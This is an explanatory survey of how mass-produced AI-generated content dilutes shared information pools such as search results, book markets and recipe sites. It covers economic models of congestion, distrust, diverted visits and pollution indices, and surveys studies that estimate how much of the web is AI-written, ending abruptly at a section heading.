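# Measuring how mass-generated content degrades search, reviews and other shared sources of information

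## What dilution is and why it is hard to measure

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text and draw pictures at almost no cost per item. People use them to fill websites, shops and inboxes with material that nobody would have paid a person to make. Some of it is useful and some is junk, popularly called "slop". Dilution is a loss in the usefulness or earnings of a whole pool of content, caused by the volume people add to it rather than by any one item replacing another. The pool can be a search engine's results, a marketplace's reviews, a shop's catalogue of novels or the applications sent to a grant officer.

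Suppose someone uses a chatbot to add a thousand thin pages for lentil soup and banana bread to a recipe site that lets anyone upload. Each has a photo, a list of ingredients and a method that would more or less work. None of the pages breaks a law, copies anybody's recipe or makes anybody ill. But cooks who want a good lentil soup now have to scroll past more near-identical pages to find one that a person has actually cooked. Deleting any one of the pages would make no noticeable difference, but deleting all thousand would make every search quicker. The Scholarly Kitchen's *the ai slop overload does not taste good* (2025) complains of real websites that offer thousands of recipes with AI photos to match.

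Much of the current use of the term "dilution" comes from copyright disputes. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the US Copyright Office uses "market dilution" for the harm that AI output may do to authors by flooding their market, even where the output copies none of their works. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes dilution in economic terms, as cheap books entering a market faster than its sales, revenue and top ranks can absorb them, so that the return and attention left for the average book fall.

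A falling average does not by itself show dilution. Adding a thousand mediocre recipes to five thousand good ones lowers the average rating, even if every cook finds the good recipes as fast as before. Statisticians call this a mix shift. Dilution requires that someone who already used the pool ends up worse off, or that the items already in it earn less. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore looked separately at novels in which they detected no AI text, and found that revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. This rules out the simplest mix shift, but the human-written novels of 2025 may have been weaker for some other reason.

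### An invented recipe site

The harm is easy to overlook because each search loses so little. As a hypothetical example, suppose a recipe-search site handles one million searches a month and an hour of a searcher's time is worth $20. If the thousand thin pages add nine seconds to the average search, each search takes five cents' worth of extra time, but the total loss is 2,500 hours, or $50,000, every month.

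The person who uploaded the pages pays none of this. Economists call such a cost an externality: it falls on people other than the one who causes it, and the one who causes it has no reason to count it. If each page earns its uploader $3 a month in advertising, the thousand pages bring in $3,000 and cost the searchers $50,000, and uploading them is still a sensible business decision. (Formal models of markets with too much content start from this gap.)

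### Three harms that look similar

When a reader stops buying a newspaper because a chatbot answers the same questions, one source has replaced another, and the newspaper can identify its competitor. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that traffic fell over a year by about 30% at CNN and around 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost, as Google's AI Overviews (generated summaries above the ordinary search results) and chatbots spread. Many things affect web traffic, so those figures alone don't show that the summaries caused the fall. Better evidence comes from a randomized field experiment cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing users' reported satisfaction. Replacement doesn't depend on volume, since a single very good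 summary could replace a source, and readers might be glad of it.

Dilution and replacement overlap. A generated novel that sells even one copy may have taken that sale from another novel. The book case is dilution because thousands of titles lose sales, a few at a time, to thousands of others, and no author can identify the book responsible.

Falsehood is a fault in a particular item. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025) reports that the food writer Eb Gargano found an AI-assembled version of her Christmas cake recipe that would have people bake a six-inch cake for three to four hours at 160°C. Somebody can check that instruction, correct it and blame whoever published it. Dilution doesn't require errors, since a thousand correct recipes can still slow every search. One wrong recipe in a small, well-kept collection ruins a cake but leaves the collection about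 as useful as it was. Errors also make the whole collection slower to use when they become common enough that cooks start checking every recipe, including the good ones.

Model collapse happens to the AI models themselves. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as the decline in a generative model's performance as developers train each new generation on more and more generated data. They write the training data for round $t$ as a mixture:

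$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_0$ is human-made data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ is the share of that output in the mixture. A model's output over-represents common patterns and under-represents rare ones, so when $\lambda_t$ is large, each generation trains on fewer rare cases than the one before. The standard remedy is to keep enough human-made data in every round of training.

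A developer who filtered every generated page out of the training data would avoid collapse, but this would not help the cook, because the recipe site would be just as slow. The site would also be slow if nobody trained another model. Collapse and dilution share a cause, since more generated pages on the web raise $\lambda_t$ for any developer who scrapes it carelessly, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

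Real cases usually mix these problems. Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers* describes all four: summaries that take the bloggers' readers, a cake recipe that would produce charcoal, generated recipes all over Pinterest, Facebook and Etsy, and the fear that AI systems will end up training on AI text if the bloggers quit. Some bloggers had also found AI-run sites cloning their entire catalogues, which is plain copying. One blogger lost 80% of her traffic and revenue in two years, but that figure doesn't show how much of the loss was due to dilution.

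### Why nobody files a report

Much of what researchers and governments know about AI going wrong comes from incident databases, which are public catalogues built mostly from news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter such a database, and the thin recipe pages would struggle at every one. The harm has to be detectable, but hardly anyone notices losing nine seconds. Someone has to recognise AI as the cause, but the pages carry no label. Someone has to make a record, but there is nothing to write down. The record has to reach a person who will report it, but a five-cent loss is not newsworthy. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

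Some incident databases would miss dilution even if everything else went well, because of how they define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists a similar limitation, which is that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce anything to report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that recorded entries tend to reflect how people report more than how often things happen.

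Adding small incidents together can reveal a large harm, but only if each incident does some harm by itself. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has no rule for combining incidents, whereas the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms require them to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Its example for AI is Grok, a chatbot that at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Adding up works there because every image has a victim. It would not work for the recipe pages, because each does about zero harm by itself, so the total would also be about zero, and the loss can be seen only by measuring the pool as a whole.

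Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, the proceedings of a workshop at Columbia University. First-order harms, such as scams and harassment, trace back to a specific piece of content. Second-order harms come from the accumulation of content and are spread across society, with no obvious event or victim. Responsibility is also spread out. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no single AI deployment undermines shared knowledge, though all of them together may.

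A harm that nobody can see is also easy to assert. Weedon and colleagues concede that the evidence for a general decline is uneven, and that generated content is not yet as dominant in some sectors as public discussion suggests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper on harms that build up through everyday use, warns of these harms but calls for careful causal inference and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. For harms too diffuse to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of prevalence and data from the platforms. Both are slower and more expensive than collecting news stories, and platforms often don't share their data.

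### Who loses, and who may gain

Readers and buyers can lose time, or settle for something worse than they would have found before. Producers, such as food writers and novelists, can lose income when the same money and attention is spread over more titles. Editors, moderators and grant officers have to look at every submission, however many arrive and whether or not each deserves a look. The US National Institutes of Health has capped the number of grant applications one person may submit in a year, and The Scholarly Kitchen attributes the cap largely to a flood of generated applications.

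Some people gain while others lose, sometimes within the same group. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them raised their monthly output. The most successful author name grossed $1.7 million from eight such titles, so some readers evidently wanted those books. Weedon and colleagues also mention writers who now get translation and editing help that used to cost too much, and audiences who knowingly enjoy the stranger kinds of slop. Whether people as a whole are worse off therefore depends on the gains as well as the losses.

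### From volume to responsibility

An investigator who knows there is a lot of mass-generated content has to answer five questions in turn to work out how much harm one company's model has done to people.

| Link | Question |
|---|---|
| Volume | How much of the pool did AI models produce? |
| Exposure | How much of what people see, click on or buy did AI models produce? |
| Comparison | What would have happened without that content? |
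| Loss | What did people lose, after subtracting what others gained? |
| Responsibility | How much of the loss would disappear without a given model or company? |

A high figure at one link does not prove that the figure at the next is also high. Volume is the link people most often measure, using detection software that makes mistakes, and it can overstate or understate the effect at later links. In the Amazon sample, books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales around launch. On a platform whose ranking favours fresh or clickable material, the share people see could also exceed the share that exists.

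High exposure to generated content may do no damage. Content farms, sites that mass-produce cheap pages for search traffic and advertising, were publishing thin recipes long before ChatGPT. If a generated page replaces an equally thin one written by a freelancer, a cook who lands on it is no worse off. The damage depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the generated content. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look for a proxy. Weedon and colleagues list what slop displaces in feeds and search results as an open question, partly because answering it requires seeing how platforms rank content, which outsiders cannot do.

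One common stand-in is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose the average search on the invented site takes 60 seconds before the flood and 72 after it, while on a similar site that bans generated pages it goes from 60 to 63. The method attributes nine of the twelve extra seconds to the flood. This is valid only if search times on both sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and most disputes about such studies are about that assumption.

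*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) applies the method to replacement, using Google's staggered introduction of AI Overviews. It compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, and finds that the summaries cut monthly search traffic to the English articles by about 5%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites another quasi-experimental estimate, of about 15%. The gap suggests that the results can depend heavily on study design.

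Even a sound comparison gives an effect in seconds or clicks, and converting that into a loss requires a measure of value. Economists often use consumer surplus, the value people get from a set of options beyond what they pay for it. A cook who would have paid $3 for a recipe and gets it free has a surplus of $3. The thin pages may reduce the total surplus by slowing everyone down, but they may also add to it if a few of them cover an unusual combination of allergies that no food writer has addressed. The $50,000 a month on the invented site is therefore a gross figure, with no such gains subtracted. Lost clicks need the same care because, according to the Wikipedia study, summaries may save readers effort even as they take traffic from publishers.

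Responsibility is even harder to measure, because so many parties contribute. Somebody wrote the prompts, a company sold the model, the site's ranking put the pages near the top and an advertising network paid for the views. Suppose one company's chatbot wrote all thousand pages. If the uploader would have quickly switched to a rival chatbot, withdrawing that model would have saved the searchers almost none of their nine seconds.

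## Specifying the harm: economic models of too much content

To measure dilution, researchers first have to specify how a larger pool could be worse for its users. Extra pages can slow down searching, make readers distrust everything in the pool, take sales from existing items, or remove the income that pays for new work. Economists have models of all these mechanisms, and more than one can operate in the same market. They require different data, and evidence for one can be evidence against another. For example, people should search longer if junk slows them down, but search less and go elsewhere if it destroys their trust.

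### Slower searches

Suppose a cook wants a good lentil soup from a site with $N$ lentil soup pages, of which $H$ are useful, and opens pages at random until one of them will do. Each page has a chance of $H/N$ of being useful, so the average number of pages the cook opens is

$$\frac{N}{H}$$

With 100 useful pages out of 200, the average is 2. If someone adds 300 useless pages, $N$ rises to 500 and the average to 5. Each useless page adds the same amount to every search, $1/H$, or 0.01 of a page here. (The formula assumes the cook may open the same page twice. Without repeats the average is $(N+1)/(H+1)$, which is nearly the same.) If a glance at a page takes three seconds, the 300 pages add nine seconds to each cook's search, the same delay as on the invented recipe site.

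Each useless page adds $1/H$ to the average delay, so the delay grows fastest for rare topics. If only ten pages on the site covered lentil soup without onions, each useless page would add 0.1 to the average, ten times as much as before.

Generated pages also slow the search only if they are worse than the pool they join. If a share $s$ of a new batch is useful, the average search gets longer only when $s$ is below $H/N$, the useful share of the existing pool. A batch that is 60% useful shortens searches on a site where half the pages are useful, and even a batch that is 30% useful does so on a site where only a fifth are. It is therefore harder to damage an already bad pool in this way, such as a corner of the web that content farms had filled before the generated pages arrived.

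The weak point of the model is the random drawing, because search engines exist to prevent it. If the site put all the useful pages first, the cook would open one page, and 300 or 300,000 thin pages further down would change nothing. Real ranking is somewhere in between. Suppose a filter removes a share $f$ of the $U$ useless pages and none of the useful ones. The cook then opens, on average,

$$1 + \frac{(1-f)\,U}{H}$$

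pages. After the flood $U$ is 400. A filter that catches three quarters of the useless pages brings the average back to 2, and one that catches 95% brings it down to 1.2, which is better than the unfiltered site managed before the flood.

Ranking can also make things worse, because uploaders can write pages that rank well without helping the cook. If the site became three times as likely to show any given useless page as any given useful one, a cook would have to open 13 pages on average to find a useful one, instead of 5.

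Congestion takes a slightly different form on social media, where the platform chooses most of what people see. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* describes a model of such a market by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu. They assume that AI tools let novices publish large amounts of barely acceptable work, which crowds the recommendation system, and that consumers can't easily tell which items come from professionals. They then gradually raise the quality of the tools from poor to expert. While the AI content is middling, consumers and professionals both lose, because good work becomes harder to come across. Once the tools are good enough, consumers, novices and professionals can all gain.

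In Zou's account of the model, consumers who could clearly identify the professionals' work would go straight to it, and the problem would disappear. A platform could test this by introducing accurate labels. If the professionals' audience did not recover, congestion was probably not why they had lost it. Goldberg and Lam (2025) also build consumer search into a model of creative goods such as images and music. In their model, the amount of congestion depends on how much cheaper AI is than human work and on how much better or worse its output is.

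All these models imply that people will open more results, or take longer, before they find something they use. If the amount of content on a site multiplied but people opened no more results per successful search, that would be evidence against congestion, at least as a harm to searchers. The extra content might still be expensive, because somebody has to pay to filter it.

### What email spam cost

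In the best-known attempt to express a congestion loss in money, *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them collected about $200 million a year worldwide. Rao and Reiley call the ratio of cost to revenue an "externality ratio", which for spam is about 100:1.

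Much of the estimated cost of spam depends on how many seconds people are assumed to spend on each message. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a blog post by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, divides the total into about $14 billion of readers' time and about $6.5 billion of spending on anti-spam technology. The $14 billion assumes that people take five seconds to deal with each message that gets past the filters, at a wage of $25 an hour. The blogger asked around and found that one second was more realistic, which would reduce the time cost to $2.8 billion, the total to about $9.3 billion and the ratio to a little under 50:1.

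So a fivefold error in one assumption halves the result, and spam still appears to cost everyone else far more than it earns spammers. Other choices make the ratio too low. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and that revenue is gross, so the spammers' actual profit was smaller. However, the ratio also leaves out the benefit to customers who were glad to find cheap pills.

For the invented recipe site, the same calculation gives $50,000 of searchers' time against $3,000 of advertising income, or about 17:1. The spam ratio can't be assumed to hold for generated content in general, because nearly everyone who receives spam wants it gone, while some readers want generated novels and recipes.

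Rao and Reiley also supposed that without filters people would receive 100 times as much spam, which by their method would cost over $1 trillion. Digitopoly objects that the cost could never get that high, because people would abandon email long before. The same objection applies to $N/H$, which grows without limit. Suppose a recipe is worth $3 to a cook whose time is worth $20 an hour. At three seconds a page, each page costs the cook about 1.7 cents, so a search isn't worth starting if it takes more than about 180 pages on average. The loss can't exceed $3 per search, however many pages anyone adds. Once people have given up on a pool, there will be no slow searches to record, so an investigator who timed only the remaining users would think it was working fairly well.

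### Distrust of the whole pool

In the congestion model, the cook can recognize a good page on sight. But readers often can't judge quality until they have bought the book or followed the advice. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) uses second-hand cars to describe what can happen then. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers reduce their offers, and in the worst case only bad cars remain.

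Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that a good cookbook is worth $12 to a reader, and its author needs $8 a copy to keep writing. A bad generated cookbook is worth $2 and costs almost nothing to make. Readers can't tell them apart before buying, so if a share $\lambda$ of the cookbooks is bad, the most they will pay is

$$12(1-\lambda) + 2\lambda = 12 - 10\lambda$$

When a fifth of the books are bad, every book sells for $10. Readers get what they pay for on average, but each good author loses $2 a copy, and each uploader of a bad book gets $8 more than it is worth. The harm is mostly a transfer from the authors to the uploaders. When the bad share passes 40%, the price falls below $8, the good authors stop selling, and readers are left with $2 books. The $4 a copy by which a good cookbook's value exceeded its cost is then lost to everyone. A market can therefore absorb bad books for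 a while, with only the authors complaining, and then deteriorate quickly.

The argument also applies to free pages if we count the time readers spend instead of the money they pay. Readers who expect little from the average page will click less, including on good pages.

Generated content can make this worse by raising $\lambda$ and by spoiling the signs of quality that readers used to rely on. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, restate the lemons argument for online information along these lines. They assume that AI can replace human labour in making poor content but only assists it in making good content, so a fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of poor content more than that of good content. Readers in the model see an unreliable sign of quality and can pay to check it. Each check makes the signs a bit more reliable for everyone else,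 but the person who checks gets only part of that benefit, so people check too little. However, low-quality content in the model may be false and may hurt readers directly, so part of the loss would occur even if the volume were small.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports a user study that simulates a lemons market in which the goods are AI systems, not AI-generated content. Users repeatedly chose from a pool of good and bad systems, and the experimenters varied how much they disclosed about each system and the share of lemons. With full disclosure, users' choices matched the systems' true quality and the lemons problem went away. This suggests that labels could also help with content if they are accurate, but accuracy can't be assumed when uploaders have a reason to mislabel.

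The study also assumes that the market is so large that a user's past experience doesn't help with the next choice. Akerlof's argument relies on a similar assumption, which I expect is its weakest when applied to content.

 Readers do learn which newspapers, food writers and novelists to trust. When strangers' work becomes a worse bet, a familiar name becomes more valuable, so established authors might hold their readers or even gain some, while unknown human authors lose them. That pattern would count against a general collapse of trust, though it would still be bad news for newcomers. The full lemons prediction is that good items earn less per sale, even when readers find them easily, and that their makers then leave. Better ranking would not prevent this unless the ranking system could see quality that readers can't. (Online reviews are a good place to look for it, since a shopper can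 rarely check one.)

### More choice and less income for each seller

New items can also be a benefit, because people differ in what they like. Economists often capture this with the logit model. Each item $j$ has an average appeal $q_j$, net of its price, and each reader also has a private liking for each item, which the model treats as a random draw. Every reader takes the item with the highest total, or nothing. The average consumer surplus is then proportional to

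$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_j e^{q_j}\Bigr)$$

where the 1 stands for the option of taking nothing. The share of readers who choose item $j$ is $e^{q_j}$ divided by the expression in brackets.

Suppose the sum over the existing items is 5, and newcomers raise it to 6. The surplus rises from $\ln 6$ to $\ln 7$, or from 1.79 to 1.95, so readers gain about 9%. The original sellers' share of readers falls from 5/6 to 5/7, so they lose about 14% of their sales. A seventh of readers now choose a newcomer. Five-sixths of those would otherwise have chosen an original item, and the rest would have taken nothing.

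Both results are dilution in the sense that existing items earn less, but readers are better off. The dispute over generated novels is roughly about this trade-off, and any welfare estimate for the book market has to weigh readers' gains against the lost earnings of existing books.

The formula can't show readers losing, because $e^{q}$ is positive however bad the item is, so every addition raises the surplus. A thousand pages with an appeal of −5, which almost nobody would choose over nothing, each add only 0.0067 to the sum, but together they add 6.7 and raise the readers' surplus by 42%. The model gives this implausible result because it draws each reader's private liking for each page separately, so there is a good chance that at least one page in the thousand will suit them. If the pages are near-copies of one lentil soup recipe, each reader's liking should be drawn only once.

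The formula also leaves out search costs, because readers in the model see every item at once and pick the best without effort. In the example with 5 and 6, the gain is 0.154 units of appeal per reader. If a unit is worth $1, the gain is about 15 cents, more than the 5 cents that nine extra seconds of searching cost at $20 an hour. If a unit is worth 30 cents, the gain is 4.6 cents, and readers end up slightly worse off. Researchers can estimate the value of a unit from how buyers react to prices. Free pages have no prices, so researchers need a substitute, such as how much further people will scroll for a page they prefer.

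The simple model predicts that more readers will buy something. In the example, the share who buy nothing falls from 16.7% to 14.3%. If total sales fell as the number of titles grew, and nothing else changed, search costs or distrust must be outweighing the extra choice. The model also implies that every original item loses the same proportion of its sales. Heavier losses among cheap romances than among biographies would show that the model is too simple and that the new titles mostly compete with similar books. Goldberg and Lam find something like the basic trade-off in their data, with generated products crowding out others while quality and variety rise.

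### Less new information

A pool can also deteriorate because people stop adding good things to it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model news producers who live off visits. Consumers spend time looking for new information, and producers earn money in proportion to the minutes that consumers spend on their sites. A share $\lambda$ of the time goes to platforms or AI answers instead. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the share of bad cookbooks.) If all information is truthful and everyone values it equally, the flow of new information is

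$$I_T = \left((1-\lambda)\,\frac{v}{c}\right)^{\frac{1}{\varepsilon-\sigma}}$$

Here $v$ is the value of new information to consumers and $c$ sets the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output ($\varepsilon$, above 1) and on how much extra time consumers spend when there is more to read ($\sigma$, between 0 and 1). With the illustrative values $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, diverting a fifth of consumers' time cuts the flow by about 14%. AI may also make information more useful or cheaper to produce, and a 25% rise in $v/c$ would cancel the loss exactly. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet therefore conclude only that, without adequate regulation, the quality of the information available may decline.

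In that version of the model nobody adds any junk, and the whole loss comes from diverted visits. Volume matters more once producers can publish lies, which cost a fraction $\theta$ of what the truth costs. Some consumers can spot lies and some can't. If the two groups are equally large and value news equally, producers stick to the truth only as long as $\theta$ is above one half. A technology that makes plausible lies much cheaper can therefore lead producers to publish some.

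This is still a model of falsehood more than of dilution. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that each producer creates distinct information, so the model can't represent a thousand near-identical but correct recipes. It comes closest to dilution in how producers earn money. The time consumers spend reading grows more slowly than the amount there is to read, so each producer earns less per item as others publish more. With $\sigma = 0.5$, doubling the total amount of information cuts revenue per item by 29%.

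*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) also focuses on diverted visits. It shows that the open web can lose its funding even if the content is truthful, the AI answers are accurate and the users are rational. An AI company that doesn't fully account for the loss of future content will send too few visitors back to the sites it relies on. Chan adds that search engines use visits to identify good sources. When visits fall, ordinary search gets worse, so more people turn to AI answers and visits fall further. If that is right, diversion could damage the ranking systems that limit congestion, and large numbers of thin pages that were harmless before might start to do harm.

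Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, puts both forces into one equation. AI reduces the fixed cost of publishing by a fraction $\eta$, which brings in more creators. It also attracts a share $\phi/(1+\phi)$ of users away from websites, where $\phi$ is the AI's ability to gather and present information. If the number of active sources without AI is $m$, the number with AI is

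$$m_{AI} = \frac{m}{(1-\eta)(1+\phi)}$$

Halving the cost of publishing doubles the number of sources, and sending half of all users to a chatbot halves that number. If both happen together, the number doesn't change, so someone who only counted sources would report that AI had no effect.

Krasowski finds that while AI is weak, improvements in it lower the average quality of what users consume, because chatbots take visits from websites without giving much in return, and cheaper publishing mainly brings in marginal creators. Once AI is good enough, the same changes raise the average, which can end up higher than it would be without AI.

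Average quality is a misleading measure, though, because it can fall while readers become better off. Suppose that in Krasowski's equations there are no chatbots, the parameter that governs how rare very good sources are is 3, and the strength of personal taste is 1. Halving the cost of publishing then lowers the average quality of what readers consume by 21%. But the readers' surplus, calculated with the logit approach, rises because they have more sources to choose from and nothing they liked before has disappeared. The fall in average quality is only a mix shift for readers, but it is real dilution for existing creators, who each lose 37% of their visits.

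To separate volume from diversion, researchers need places where one changed and the other didn't. AI summaries divert visits without adding any pages, so Google's introduction of them is useful for measuring diversion. A marketplace with many generated listings but no AI answers would isolate volume. Krasowski's model could also yield a rough split. If 20% of users rely on chatbots, $\phi$ is 0.25. If the number of sources has meanwhile grown by 60%, the equation implies that AI has halved the cost of publishing. That only works if nothing else changed the number of sources, which is unlikely.

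The claim that fewer visits lead to less new work also needs its own evidence. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* points out that Wikipedia earns nothing from advertising or subscriptions, but that earlier research suggests its contributors write more when more people read them, so even volunteers might do less if visits fall. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a further loss, in which the best publishers are the first to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and the material that remains open gets worse, much as good sellers leave the market in Akerlof's model. However, large publishers that block these programs lose traffic compared with those that don't.

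*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, presents a model in which visits don't necessarily fall. People who see a summary are less likely to click, and read fewer pages when they do, but a site's total visits can rise if the summaries put it in front of many more people. The strongest evidence against the whole mechanism would be a large fall in visits while the flow of original reporting, tested recipes or Wikipedia edits held steady for several years. That would suggest producers were working for something other than visits. A count of all new pages wouldn't be enough to test this, because generated pages could hide a fall in original work.

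### Putting "information pollution" into a formula

Some researchers have tried to combine these effects into one number. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, add a penalty to the ordinary account of what a consumer gets from a purchase:

$$U = \theta q - p - \beta \ln(1 + \eta D_A)$$

A consumer who cares about quality to degree $\theta$ buys an item of quality $q$ at price $p$. $D_A$ is the volume of AI content, $\eta$ is a scaling factor (different from Krasowski's $\eta$), and $\beta$ is how much the noise bothers people. The penalty applies to every buyer, including those who buy only human-made work, so it represents the search cost that the logit formula omits.

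In the baseline simulation, AI raises the share of consumers who buy anything from 14.4% to 48.2% and total welfare by 261%. The average price reportedly falls by 72.3%, although the listed prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42%. When $\beta$ is 0.5, more AI always raises welfare. At higher values, welfare first rises and then falls as AI content spreads, and at 2.5 and above it falls sharply.

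Everything therefore depends on the assumed value of $\beta$. Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.0 because, according to their parameter table, this value produces an inverted U, so the inverted U is built into the model and isn't an empirical finding. The 18% of human creators who survive in their simulation isn't a forecast either, because they used a search algorithm to look for settings in which some humans survive and AI is still widely used.

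The model also assumes that the penalty is logarithmic, so each addition does less harm than the one before, whereas in the $N/H$ model every useless page does the same harm. Researchers could test this by comparing search times on similar sites with different amounts of generated content. The penalty is in the same units as the price, so it is the amount a consumer would pay to be rid of the noise. To estimate $\beta$, a platform could hide generated items from a random group of users and measure how much time they save and how much more they buy.

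Zhang and Zhang earlier proposed an Information Pollution Index, a weighted sum of four quantities. They accept that nobody can observe these quantities directly and suggest a substitute for each.

| Part of the index | Proposed substitute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution density | Low-quality items' share of everything a platform shows | Someone has to decide which items are low-quality |
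| Welfare loss | User complaints, weighted by severity, per item shown | Hardly anyone complains about losing nine seconds |
| Decay of trust | How many more users leave after high exposure than after low exposure | Users may have nowhere else to go |
| Technology risk | How much less accurate detectors are on new AI models | It concerns how hard generated content is to spot, not the harm it does |

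The weights are harder to obtain than the parts. Each part's weight is its marginal effect on social welfare, divided by the sum of the effects of all four parts. Calculating this requires already knowing how much harm each part does, which would make the index largely unnecessary. Zhang and Zhang suggest setting the weights using a mix of theory, data and expert judgment, which is reasonable, but the result would then depend a good deal on judgment.

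Zhang and Zhang tested the index only in a simulation, with 100 producers, 300 consumers and parameters that they chose. The index and welfare had a correlation of −0.839, which they take as support. Some of that correlation is automatic, because one of the index's four parts measures lost welfare. The index also doesn't always rank policies correctly. In their comparison of six policy settings, the joint policy produces the highest welfare, 79.82, with an index of 0.636. A technical intervention produces lower welfare, 79.34, but a better (lower) index, 0.622. A regulator who chose by the index would have picked the worse policy, though the gap in welfare is small.

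The first and third rows of the table are useful even without weights. A platform with a workable way to classify items could compute both from records it already keeps, and the comparison of departures would be convincing if the platform varied exposure at random. Outsiders don't have these records and can't run that experiment, so they have mostly had to start by counting the generated pages they can find.

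## Counting generated content on the web

Three studies from 2026 put the generated share of the web at about 10%, about 35% and about half. The researchers counted different things, so these figures do not necessarily conflict. Every such count requires researchers to define the pool, draw a sample, decide what counts as "generated", run a detector (software that estimates whether an AI model produced a text), correct for the detector's mistakes, and state how uncertain the result is. The choices made at several of these steps can double or halve the estimate.

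### The pool and the sample

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so researchers start from an archive. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, saves a snapshot of publicly accessible pages about once a month, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of pages in its Wayback Machine. Crawlers can't reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and some sites block them, so counts from these archives leave out much of social media.

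Researchers can count everything an archive holds (the stock) or only what people have recently added (the flow). Suppose the invented recipe site has 6,000 recipes, 2,600 of them uploaded in the past year, including the thousand thin pages. Generated pages then make up 17% of the stock and 38% of the flow. The stock figure is closer to what a cook might come across today, but it will rise toward 38% if uploads continue at the same mix.

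For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

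The 35% is less reliable than the 10%. According to the methodology section of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of the pages in a snapshot have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. If they were typical, pages from after ChatGPT would make up only about a quarter of the July 2026 snapshot, since 35% of a quarter is about 9%, close to the 10%. That share would be surprisingly small. More likely, undated new pages contain less AI text than dated ones, perhaps because publishers date articles and blog posts more often than shop or contact pages.

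Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured AI text only among new pages. They sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, taking at most one page per site. By mid-2025, about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Taking one page per site gives a content farm with 20,000 recipes the same weight as a plumber's site with five pages. A random sample of pages would draw from the farm 4,000 times as often as from the plumber's site. They also ran the detector only on each page's longest paragraph, so a tested recipe under a long generated introduction would count as AI.

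The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite. It also starts from Common Crawl, but covers only English articles and listicles of at least 100 words with a publication date. Graphite classified 55,400 of them. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The count excludes shop pages, forums and company home pages, and articles are what people most often ask a chatbot to write for a website.

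Sampling error is small for samples of this size. With 10,000 pages and a share of 10%, it would typically move the result by no more than 0.6 percentage points either way. It matters more for small groups. For example, the 0.76% that Bestvater and colleagues give for .gov pages in early 2026 comes to about five pages out of 669.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked domains link to a given one. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, sampling small groups more heavily and then weighting each group by its real number of pages. They estimate that 24% of pages across all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with 11.6% in the best-linked tier and 27.5% in the least-linked one.

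### What counts as generated

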